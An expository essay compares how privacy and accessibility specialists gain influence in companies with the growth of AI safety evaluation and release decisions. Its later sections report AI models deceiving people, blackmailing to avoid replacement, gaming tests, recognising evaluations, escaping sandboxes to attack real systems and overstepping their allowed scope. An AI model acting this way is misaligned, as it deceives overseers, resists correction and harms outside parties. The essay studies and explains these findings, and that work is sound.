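The number of privacy and accessibility certificates is a poor guide to the state of products. People earn a certificate by passing an exam, but it gives them no power over a product. Neither profession requires a licence, so a company can release an app that no certified person has seen. *Skill, Will, or Both?* (2025), a study of accessibility professionals, cites 2019 research that found accessibility faults in nearly 97% of about 500 popular Android apps. The study gives no indication that the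 profession's growth had changed this.

### What privacy officers said, and what engineers said

*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), by the law scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, gives the most favourable account of privacy specialists. It was the first study in fifteen years of how companies managed privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders. Samarin and colleagues put the number of interviews at 53.

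American privacy law had so many gaps that these officers could have complied with it by doing very little. According to Waldman's summary of the findings, they treated the law as a minimum. They described themselves as stewards of customers' data and said their main task was to keep customers' trust, which meant anticipating what people would object to.

The officers credited three outside pressures: the FTC, state laws that made companies disclose data breaches, and campaigners and journalists. The FTC's standard was vague and covered more with each case. A company could not comply by completing a fixed list of tasks, so it needed someone who could judge what the FTC might challenge next. In 1994, Smith had blamed vague law for companies' neglect of privacy. Vague rules later gave the officers influence, probably because the FTC had begun to act as a privacy regulator in the late 1990s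 and companies could now expect to answer for misjudging what the rules required.

The officers recommended a senior privacy lead with access to the chief executive and the board, and trained staff in each business unit who could notice problems while a product was still being planned. Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that companies organised this way protected privacy better. They later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK, and also spoke to engineers, lawyers and regulators, according to IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*. German and American officers had more room to innovate than those elsewhere. But Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) noted in *Privacy in Europe* how little anyone knew about the relative strengths of the national systems.

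Waldman put similar questions to people who build products. In 2016 and 2017 he interviewed engineers, programmers and web designers, as well as lawyers at outside firms, and his article draws on 40 of these interviews. Many of the technologists thought that privacy meant giving users notice or encrypting their data. Few remembered discussing a design one-to-one with a lawyer or a privacy specialist. Eleven recalled hearing about privacy only when they joined the company. One of them was shown a five-minute video, and another was warned not to leave sensitive material at the gym. Some employers had privacy checklists meant to guide design, but many engineers did not know about them. A programmer with a long list of tasks said that privacy "didn't get done" because it was not essential to the company's success.

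Google created a privacy team in 2010 after several failures, and said that its members worked with product designers. Several former employees told Waldman that the team concentrated on security and stayed largely apart from design work. It often acted as a separate department that cleared products at the end. One former employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". In a later book, *Industry Unbound*, Waldman argues that privacy professionals can themselves come to mistake paperwork for compliance with the law.

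| | Bamberger and Mulligan, American interviews | Waldman |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | Chief privacy officers | Technologists and outside lawyers |
| How the researchers found them | Reputation among peers, then referrals | Referrals, conferences and a mailing list |
| Employers | Leading companies | Technology companies from start-ups to Google and Facebook |
| What they knew at first hand | Policy, budgets and access to executives | Daily design work, or the drafting of privacy notices |

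Both accounts can be true of the same company. A privacy officer may have persuaded the board to require privacy checks, while an engineer several levels down has never heard of them. Waldman presents his findings as evidence that the officers' ideas had not yet reached the people who design products. The samples also differ in ways that would produce a gap even if everyone described their work accurately. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for leaders, so their results are weak evidence about the average company. Waldman's interviews included start-ups where neither the engineers nor the executives thought much about privacy.

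The studies conflict more directly over whether specialists shape products. If specialists regularly did, most engineers should have met one. Waldman's evidence is stronger on this point because he asked the people who would have received the advice. It is not conclusive, because a product manager may have dropped a risky feature before any engineer heard of it, and because 40 people found partly through friends of friends cannot represent an industry. Neither study tested the products. A better study would interview the privacy officer and the engineers at the same company, then examine its products.

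### Privacy engineers and champions

Privacy engineers might close this gap, because they have the technical training to work directly with programmers. Between late 2023 and late 2024, Samarin and colleagues interviewed 27 people in the United States who regarded themselves as privacy engineers, whatever their job title. Most said the role had no agreed definition. Some wrote code or designed systems, while others mainly gave advice. Coworkers sometimes confused privacy engineers with security staff.

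Almost all of them spent much of their time reviewing planned products and recommending changes. One also described checking afterwards that the team had made the changes, which goes beyond box-ticking.

Most of them found it hard to turn legal requirements into engineering requirements. Suppose a lawyer tells a team to delete personal data the company no longer needs. The privacy engineer has to find every database, backup and log that holds a copy, decide with the lawyer when each copy stops being necessary, and write a rule that a program can carry out. Twenty American states now have general privacy laws, so the rule may depend on where the customer lives. Samarin and colleagues also cite a study of 30 people on both sides of this exchange, which found serious communication problems. Developers sometimes came to see privacy requirements as an obstacle, and relations could become hostile.

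Employers rarely had a formal way to judge privacy engineers' work. Managers relied on conversations, colleagues' opinions and the absence of privacy incidents. An engineer who persuades a team not to collect location data may prevent a scandal, but nobody can count scandals that did not happen. The product team, by contrast, can show how many people used its new feature. One interviewee said that impact mattered, "but also how peers perceive you". Concern about peers' opinions may discourage a specialist from delaying a colleague's launch. Samarin and colleagues suggest several other measures. One, the number of incidents avoided, also depends on counting events that did not happen. Another, whether product plans include privacy controls, would be easier to check.

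Most of the interviewees worked in California, half worked for organisations with at least 100,000 people, and 35% reported earning $300,000 or more a year. A privacy engineer at a small firm may have a very different job. The study also relies on specialists' descriptions of their own work, as Bamberger and Mulligan's did. It shows that a more technical privacy role now exists, but not that ordinary engineers would give Waldman different answers today.

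Privacy champions are already part of the product team, so they can raise privacy in everyday conversation. Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 12 champions, who talked about privacy over coffee and in company chat channels, and brought together teams whose priorities clashed. Managers could encourage them with money, public credit or a T-shirt. The champions also wanted formal privacy procedures to cite in arguments, because their enthusiasm was not always enough to persuade colleagues.

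Champions may leave companies that treat privacy badly, which are the companies that need them most. All 12 interviewees already cared strongly about privacy, and the interviews do not measure how much they changed their products. Tahaei and colleagues recommend that companies also set aside paid time and staff for privacy, since companies otherwise tend to put features and security first.

### How accessibility teams win support

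Azenkot, Hanley and Baker interviewed 30 specialists at 13 companies for *How Accessibility Practitioners Promote the Creation of Accessible Products in Large Companies* (2021). Seventeen worked in a central accessibility team, six worked in a team attached to a large product, and seven were champions with another main job. All but one of the companies had a central team. These teams were small, so they depended on others to do most of the work. One team of six estimated that it had about 200 volunteer advocates around the company.

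Much of their work was teaching. Some teams spoke to all new employees, partly so that nobody could later claim they hadn't known about accessibility. Others held regular office hours for developers who were stuck. One company trained its champions in three levels. At the first level, they learned basic etiquette and set up their computers for accessibility testing, and at the third they became subject experts.

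Specialists also adjusted their arguments to the listener. One found that colleagues gave a feature higher priority when it was presented as "eyes-free", and so useful to anyone, than when it was presented as being for blind people. Another described designers who wanted pale text for less important information. The designers changed their minds after watching a customer with low vision enlarge the page on a very large monitor and still fail to read the text at the bottom.

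Changing developers' tools required less persuasion. Many teams built accessibility into their company's component library, the ready-made buttons, menus and forms that developers assemble into products. A developer who used one of these buttons got its keyboard support without knowing how it worked. At one company, the programming software also warned developers when they inserted a component that needed a label for screen readers. These changes could reach every product that used the library, including those whose developers had skipped the training. They resemble the changed default that improved students' code in the CodeA11y experiment.

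Written specifications had a similar effect. Developers told to build a menu for a mouse often left out keyboard control because nobody had asked for it. Some companies therefore added accessibility details to the specification and reviewed them before coding began. A champion said separate accessibility reviews had cut the number of problems needing later repair by 40% to 50%, based on the company's own studies. The interview includes no details of how the company made the comparison.

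Azenkot and colleagues did not test any products or speak to the developers who received the training, so their study is good evidence of how specialists try to gain influence, but not of which methods work best. It also covers only very large companies, which can afford central teams.

### Decisions outside the specialists' reach

AI has moved some accessibility decisions to people who may not recognise them as such. A data scientist told Moharana and colleagues about analysing speech recordings, some of which were unintelligible. A coworker thought these probably came from people with speech disabilities. The data scientist could not confirm this and had no plan for handling such recordings, so the team left them out. If developers use an analysis like this to improve a voice product, the product may work less well for people with speech disabilities, though no accessibility specialist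 made or approved the decision to exclude the recordings.

A safety analyst described a different conflict. A team wanted to let blind users ask an AI model questions about a picture, but the company's safety filter would block descriptions of sexual content that sighted users could see in the same picture. The analyst thought the team should depart from the company's responsible AI policy in this case. An accessibility specialist who reviewed only the buttons and menus would have missed the problem, because the filter caused it.

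Even staff who recognised a problem could struggle to find help. A product manager remembered a central team with office hours, which the company had apparently replaced with templates and self-service tools. The design manager who described the missing captions had found an accessibility expert for her project, then lost that contact in a reorganisation and layoffs. She eventually did the work herself. For six months she added accessibility requirements to documents, arranged tests and reminded colleagues, until the company created a formal role, by which time she thought people had grown tired of hearing her talk about it.

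### What gives a specialist influence

No study has compared companies that differ only in how they organise their specialists, so it is unclear which of the possible sources of influence matters most. The interviews do show what tends to go wrong when one of these sources is missing.

A specialist's place in the organisation affects whom they can persuade. Privacy engineers in legal departments told Samarin and colleagues that they could easily invoke the law but struggled to get technical changes made. Those in engineering departments had more influence over systems but found it harder to win the lawyers' approval. One accessibility specialist told Azenkot and colleagues that accessibility teams often begin in engineering and later move to design, where they can act before anyone writes code. Specialists placed in each product team also get involved early, but they still need a central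 team with access to senior executives if a product manager refuses to listen.

Budgets matter because a specialist's advice usually creates work for someone else. A research manager told Moharana and colleagues that every AI accessibility project returned to the question of who would pay for the data, the staff and the user studies. He thought product teams should include these costs in their original plans. If they don't, accessibility has to compete for money the team has already allocated to features. A separate central budget avoids this, but executives can cut it without stopping any particular product, as the lost experts and Meta's cuts to its risk staff suggest.

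Authority over release is more useful when the rules specify exactly what stops a launch. At the company Moharana and colleagues studied, products had to meet minimum accessibility guidelines, and only senior leaders could grant exceptions, usually temporary ones. This gave staff a strong argument about missing captions but much less help with the wheelchair stereotype or the safety filter, which the guidelines did not clearly cover. The GDPR strengthens data protection officers differently, by having them report to the highest level of management and barring companies from dismissing them for doing their job. But their role is to advise and monitor, and conflict-of-interest rules prevent them from also deciding how the company uses personal data.

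Outside pressure can lead companies to hire specialists and to listen to them. Some of the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had their jobs because of FTC cases against their employers, and Section 508 sometimes led companies to hire accessibility staff. A privacy engineer told Samarin and colleagues that companies took security more seriously than privacy, partly because a security chief could go to prison after an incident.

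Waldman also found that companies under strong regulatory pressure were better at making privacy part of design. Google is a partial exception. It was under the FTC's Buzz order for most of the period its former employees described, but it could satisfy that order while its privacy team remained at the end of the design process. Netflix's captioning settlement, by contrast, required a specific result by a set date, and anyone responsible for accessibility there could insist on both.

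## How AI safety evaluation developed as a technique, 2019 to 2026

AI safety evaluators have had to work out what to count, whereas Netflix and the National Association of the Deaf could count the programmes that lacked captions. Evaluators have changed their methods several times since 2019 as models have become more capable.

### From model cards to dangerous capabilities

In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each trained model, stating what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example card gave a smile detector's error rates separately by age and sex. Developers fill in the card themselves, as software vendors fill in a VPAT, and the proposal mostly left the choice of tests to them.

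Many of the tests came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. Developers chose different benchmarks, so their results were hard to compare. In 2022 a Stanford team tested 30 language models on HELM, a common suite of 42 scenarios, and measured bias and toxic language as well as accuracy. Before that, the average model had been tested on only 18% of the suite's core scenarios.

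A fixed set of questions misses attacks its writers did not think of. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In 2022, Anthropic published nearly 39,000 such attempts by paid workers. The same year, researchers at DeepMind had one language model write questions intended to draw offensive replies from another, which was much cheaper than paying people to write them.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4 in March 2023 drew attention to a different kind of test. More than 50 outside experts had probed the model, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether it could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers, and found it ineffective at doing so. In one exercise, with a researcher carrying out some of the steps, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a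 robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The exercise showed that the model could deceive someone to complete a task, but not how often it would do so, since nobody had repeated the exercise hundreds of times under the same conditions.

### How an evaluation is built now

Evaluators now have standard software for running a scenario repeatedly. A well-known example is Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released in 2024. The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* shows how an evaluator assembles a test from separate parts. The imitation office with the forbidden spreadsheet could be built from them like this:

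| Part | Its job | In the office test |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplies each task, any files it needs, and the right answer or marking guidance | The request to total the travel costs, the five spreadsheets, the note with the password, and the marking rule |
| Solver | Gets a response from the model, in one step or many | An agent that acts, looks at the result and acts again until it submits an answer |
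| Tools | Let the agent do things | Commands for listing and opening files |
| Sandbox | Keeps the agent's actions inside an isolated computer | The imitation office |
| Scorer | Marks each run | A program that looks for use of the password, or a second model that reads the final message |
| Epochs | Set the number of repeats | 200 |
| Log | Stores the messages, actions and scores | What a person reads to check the marks |

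Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can test a new model on the same office, or keep the model and replace the scorer. Inspect also comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In one of its sample tests, an agent searches a computer for hidden text, and the scorer only checks whether that text appears in the answer.

Free-form answers usually need a model to grade them. In one of the framework's built-in scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another model. That may do little harm in a quiz about computer security, but a model that writes a vague closing message because it treats it as an adequate confession will probably give that message a passing grade.

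An evaluator also has to decide how isolated the sandbox should be. In a 2026 test of hacking ability, UK AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people outside the test. AISI then paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming them, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run.

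### Quality control in a shared collection

Developers can download axe-core's rules and trust that other people have tested them. Inspect Evals aims at something similar. It is a shared collection of evaluations for the Inspect framework, and volunteers rewrite published benchmarks to run in it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports lessons from eight months of maintaining the collection, which then held just over 70 evaluations.

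Contributors run a leading model on part of each rewritten benchmark, and the score should come within 5% of the published one. Larger differences were fairly common, often because the exact settings were unpublished, such as the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Some of the original code also had bugs. Reviewers also read the logs to check that a capable model or a person could complete the tasks. A broken tool can make a model look incapable, and in a safety test it can make an agent look safe, because an agent that cannot open any files cannot open a forbidden one.

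Because of the cost, contributors often tested only a random portion of a benchmark, capped at $100 or 10% to 20% of the data, which might miss rare but important cases. Automated tests covered basic functions, but people had to repeat the manual tests whenever the code changed.

Abbas and colleagues also concluded that the common practices of relying on a single run and ranking models by average score without stating the uncertainty were unsound. They recommend comparing two models task by task. Suppose models A and B go through the same 100 scenarios, and A fails 20 while B fails 12 of those 20 and no others. If an analyst treats the results as two unrelated samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 18 percentage points, so B's lead could be chance. A paired comparison takes into account that B did better on eight scenarios and worse on none, which narrows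 the interval to about 3 to 13 points.

*Inspect Evals* now accepts code only from approved contributors, according to its current notice. Anyone else who finds a fault in an evaluation can report it, with logs that show the problem. Evaluators can also keep a test in their own repository and list it in a public register. These rules probably make review more manageable, but a listing is weaker evidence of quality than a maintainer's check.

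### Audits run by AI models

Writing a convincing office takes time, and each one tests only a few behaviours. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool built on Inspect that has AI models do most of the work. An audit runs roughly as follows:

1. A researcher describes in a few sentences what to look for, for example whether a model will hide its own mistake from an employer.
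2. An "auditor" model invents the company, writes the target model's instructions and makes up tools for it to use.
3. The auditor plays the user and also writes the results of the tools, so when the target opens a file, the auditor composes its contents. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
4. A "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception or flattery.
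5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic first tried 111 such descriptions on 14 models. One group of scenarios tested whether a model would report its employer for wrongdoing. Some models did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They may have been reacting more to a familiar kind of story than to actual harm, and a count of reports alone would not have revealed this.

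An auditor adapts to each target, which helps it find unexpected behaviour but means that no two models take quite the same test. Petri's scores are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for estimating how often a behaviour occurs. The auditor may also write a file that contradicts an earlier one, or an email no employee would send, and the target may notice. In January 2026 Anthropic added a check that steers the auditor away from unrealistic steps.

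### How good are the graders?

People usually check an AI grader by marking some of the same runs themselves. But overall agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. If an agent fails 14 of 200 runs, a grader that passes every run agrees with a perfect human marker 93% of the time. It is more useful to measure separately how many real failures the grader misses and how many good runs it flags. A grader that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 3% of the good runs will report about 17 failures. That total is close to the true 14, but it includes about six good runs and leaves out about three real failures.

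Graders can also respond to the wrong features of an answer. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 AI graders and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a grader's preferences by up to 98%. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras and colleagues found that changing the style of harmful answers raised the share that graders missed by up to 24 percentage points. Some graders missed every harmful answer written to fool them. A developer who trains a model against such a grader might get a model that apologises more but is no safer.

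UK AISI was more careful with a program that looks for cheating in its tests. It revised the program several times to reduce false alarms, estimated how much cheating the program missed by running it on cases people had already found, and presented the resulting figures as lower bounds.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI graders marked some runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. After skimming those runs, the author thought the graders had a bug, because the model's explanations sounded honest. On a closer look, the author found that the model had reported slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, so the graders were right.

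### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

An accurate grader doesn't help if the task measures the wrong thing. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half tried to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that have no clear and agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The review covered published papers, so it doesn't show how well AI companies design their internal tests.

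An additional problem with tests of agents is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in a popular customer service benchmark. Some requests were impossible under the airline's rules, so the correct outcome was an unchanged database, and the scorer gave the same pass to an agent that properly refused and one that never responded. A safety test that checks only for forbidden actions has the same flaw, so evaluators often also report whether the agent completed its legitimate work.

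Scores also vary with the wording of the questions and with chance. Lunardi and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the questions in six common benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell noticeably. Accurate scores matter more for safety evaluation than for ranking models, because a company that sets a maximum failure rate has to compare the score itself with that limit. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested the effect of chance by putting 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the same model refused under some combinations and complied under others. The largest commercial models may be more consistent, but testing that requires repeated runs.

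### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness, the problem Apollo Research encountered when it tested GPT-6 Astra, is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

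A way of asking questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models. The scores also measure only what a model can do when someone raises the subject, not whether it takes the subject into account unprompted.

To detect whether a model is aware of being tested, researchers search its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its o3 model began to comment on alignment tests during training meant to improve its abilities. The share of runs with such comments rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Awareness may therefore grow without anyone intending it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within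 months.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is the highest recent figure, and it comes from research behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

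Other tests produce far fewer such comments. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave 15 models questions with hints about the preferred answer, and 11 of them showed awareness in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates when testing whether models exploit loopholes. These studies used different models, so they don't contradict AISI's result, but a rate from one test is not necessarily a general property of a model.

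A model's written comments can also understate its awareness of being tested. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety case that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

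### Does awareness change behaviour?

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. The model did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The difference may not be due entirely to what the model believed, because it might have been more likely to mention a test in runs where it was already inclined to be cautious.

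Experiments that change what the model is told or what it writes avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. peralice took a task on which models often cheated and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, which comes from a single task, tentative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers inserted comments about being tested into models' reasoning, or removed them. In one study this changed how often models acted covertly, but in another, on openly available models, it made little difference to their answers.

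*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real work. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would respect at work. OpenAI's study of o3 noted that a model can similarly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the way to pass is to follow every instruction.

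A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. In the AISI incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software and used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

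### Reading the 96% figure

The figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 was pretending to be safe in 96% of runs, because a model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that it can't tell, and act as it would have anyway. Anthropic encourages this in its published principles for Claude, where it allows the model to mention that it suspects a test but asks it to behave as if the consequences may be real.

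The figure does make good results harder to interpret. If the model mentioned a test in 20% of runs, an evaluator could compare those runs with the rest. At 96%, only about eight runs in 200 would be left to compare, and the model may have recognised the test in some of those without saying so.

Anthropic also has a measure that ties evaluation awareness more closely to behaviour. Its investigators look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity, and a judge model classifies whether those signs are connected to a particular choice the model made. Such a connection was found in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company does not estimate whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much. The objection is fair, because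 a 43% rate could be nearly harmless if awareness mostly changed the wording of replies, but serious if it determined whether the model attempted sabotage.

Bad results are easier to use than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasoned that the setting was simulated. The incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 gave the same kind of reason while acting against real people. When results are good, some evaluators have concluded that they cannot give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

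There are four partial remedies. Researchers can adjust a model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it were in real use, although outsiders seldom have the access this requires. Li and colleagues want developers to publish, next to each safety result, how easily models can recognise the test. OpenAI now tracks the gap between how its models behave in tests and in real use. It has also built tests from failures that occurred in real use, and reports that when its models improved on those tests, they also behaved more safely in real use. Of the four remedies, this last one gives the most direct evidence that test scores carry over to real use, but it covers only failures that someone has already noticed.

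## How safety evaluation entered release decisions and law, 2023 to 2026

A safety test affects a product only if someone has to act on a bad result. In 2023 AI companies began to publish promises to act on such results. The research group METR proposed Responsible Scaling Policies, in which a developer states in advance what it will do if tests show that a model has become dangerous. Anthropic published the first that September. In December OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework, under which a model's risk level determines whether the company may release it or develop it further. Sixteen companies made similar promises to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the company's progress on them.

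The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Both thresholds depend on what a model can do, while tests like the imitation office examine how it behaves when it has the chance.

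Nobody outside the company could enforce such a framework. In 2025 The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety manager at OpenAI, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Safety evaluation was then voluntary in Britain and the United States, so no regulator could require a longer review.

### An evaluation that caused an incident

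In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, has collected the details. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised channel, and about 700 took part in the attack.

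OpenAI had chances to stop the test. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI had software to monitor models' written reasoning but had not run it on these evaluations. It discovered that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

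OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the tighter safeguards to the incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

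Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra before defining the safeguards for it. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, so the framework did not specify safeguards for such a model. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and published the system card, its safety report for the launch, two days later. The criticism is fair, because a company that defines safeguards after building a model is under pressure to choose whatever it can have ready by launch.

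### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release because of safety concerns. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways:

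- Deception: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.
- Scope: it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The public knows little about the standard the model failed to meet. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and did not say what failure rate would have been acceptable. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework don't show what the standard was, because they cover dangerous abilities, while Jain's objections were about the model's conduct.

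Jain's comparison with the previous model resembles what programmers call a regression test, a check that a new version hasn't broken something that used to work. This standard is easy to apply because nobody has to decide how much deception is acceptable, but if one model is bad, the standard for the next one is low.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though, in two tests, it failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. The company also added instructions to its coding tool that substantially reduced the omissions. Someone therefore had to judge whether the decline was small enough, or the remedy good enough, to release the model.

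It isn't publicly clear who made the final decision on GPT-6.1. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee can also halt a release under agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, later testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance.

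Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. The committee's members are all part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Everyone on the non-profit's board except Kolter also sits on the board of the company that the non-profit oversees.

### Staff who argue from product quality

The cancellation is good evidence that a behavioural evaluation can stop a product, since OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in the following weeks. But the model's faults were also ordinary product faults, because a customer who pays an agent to update a database doesn't want a false report that the update is finished.

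Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics in industry and found that they often relied on this overlap. Most had little authority and did not own the products they wanted to change, so they had to negotiate with the teams that did. They built tools and procedures that many teams could reuse, and tied their work to what the company already did. They could tell a product team that a check would prepare it for regulation, or that a biased result was an ordinary defect that belonged in quality assurance.

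These arguments led to some changes but also limited what the staff could ask for. If a speech system fails for some customers, an ethics specialist can call that a quality problem. That argument helps little when a product works perfectly but harms people who never bought it. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", the small part of ethics that also serves compliance or quality. They thought regulation might widen it.

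The interviews took place before the laws described below applied. They recorded what staff said about their own influence and did not include tests of the products. Safety evaluators at OpenAI clearly had more power in September 2026 than most of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. That power would face a harder test if customers liked a model that endangered only people other than themselves. In June, when the people at risk were at Hugging Face, OpenAI let the evaluation continue.

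### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI described its new procedure on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account:

| Move | What OpenAI checks first | What changes |
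|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | Alignment, and how easily people can monitor the model. Some tests replay records of real coding work | The model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code |
| From staff use to public release | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks, and warnings that came up during staff use. Outsiders also test the most capable models | Many more users, some of whom will try to misuse the model |

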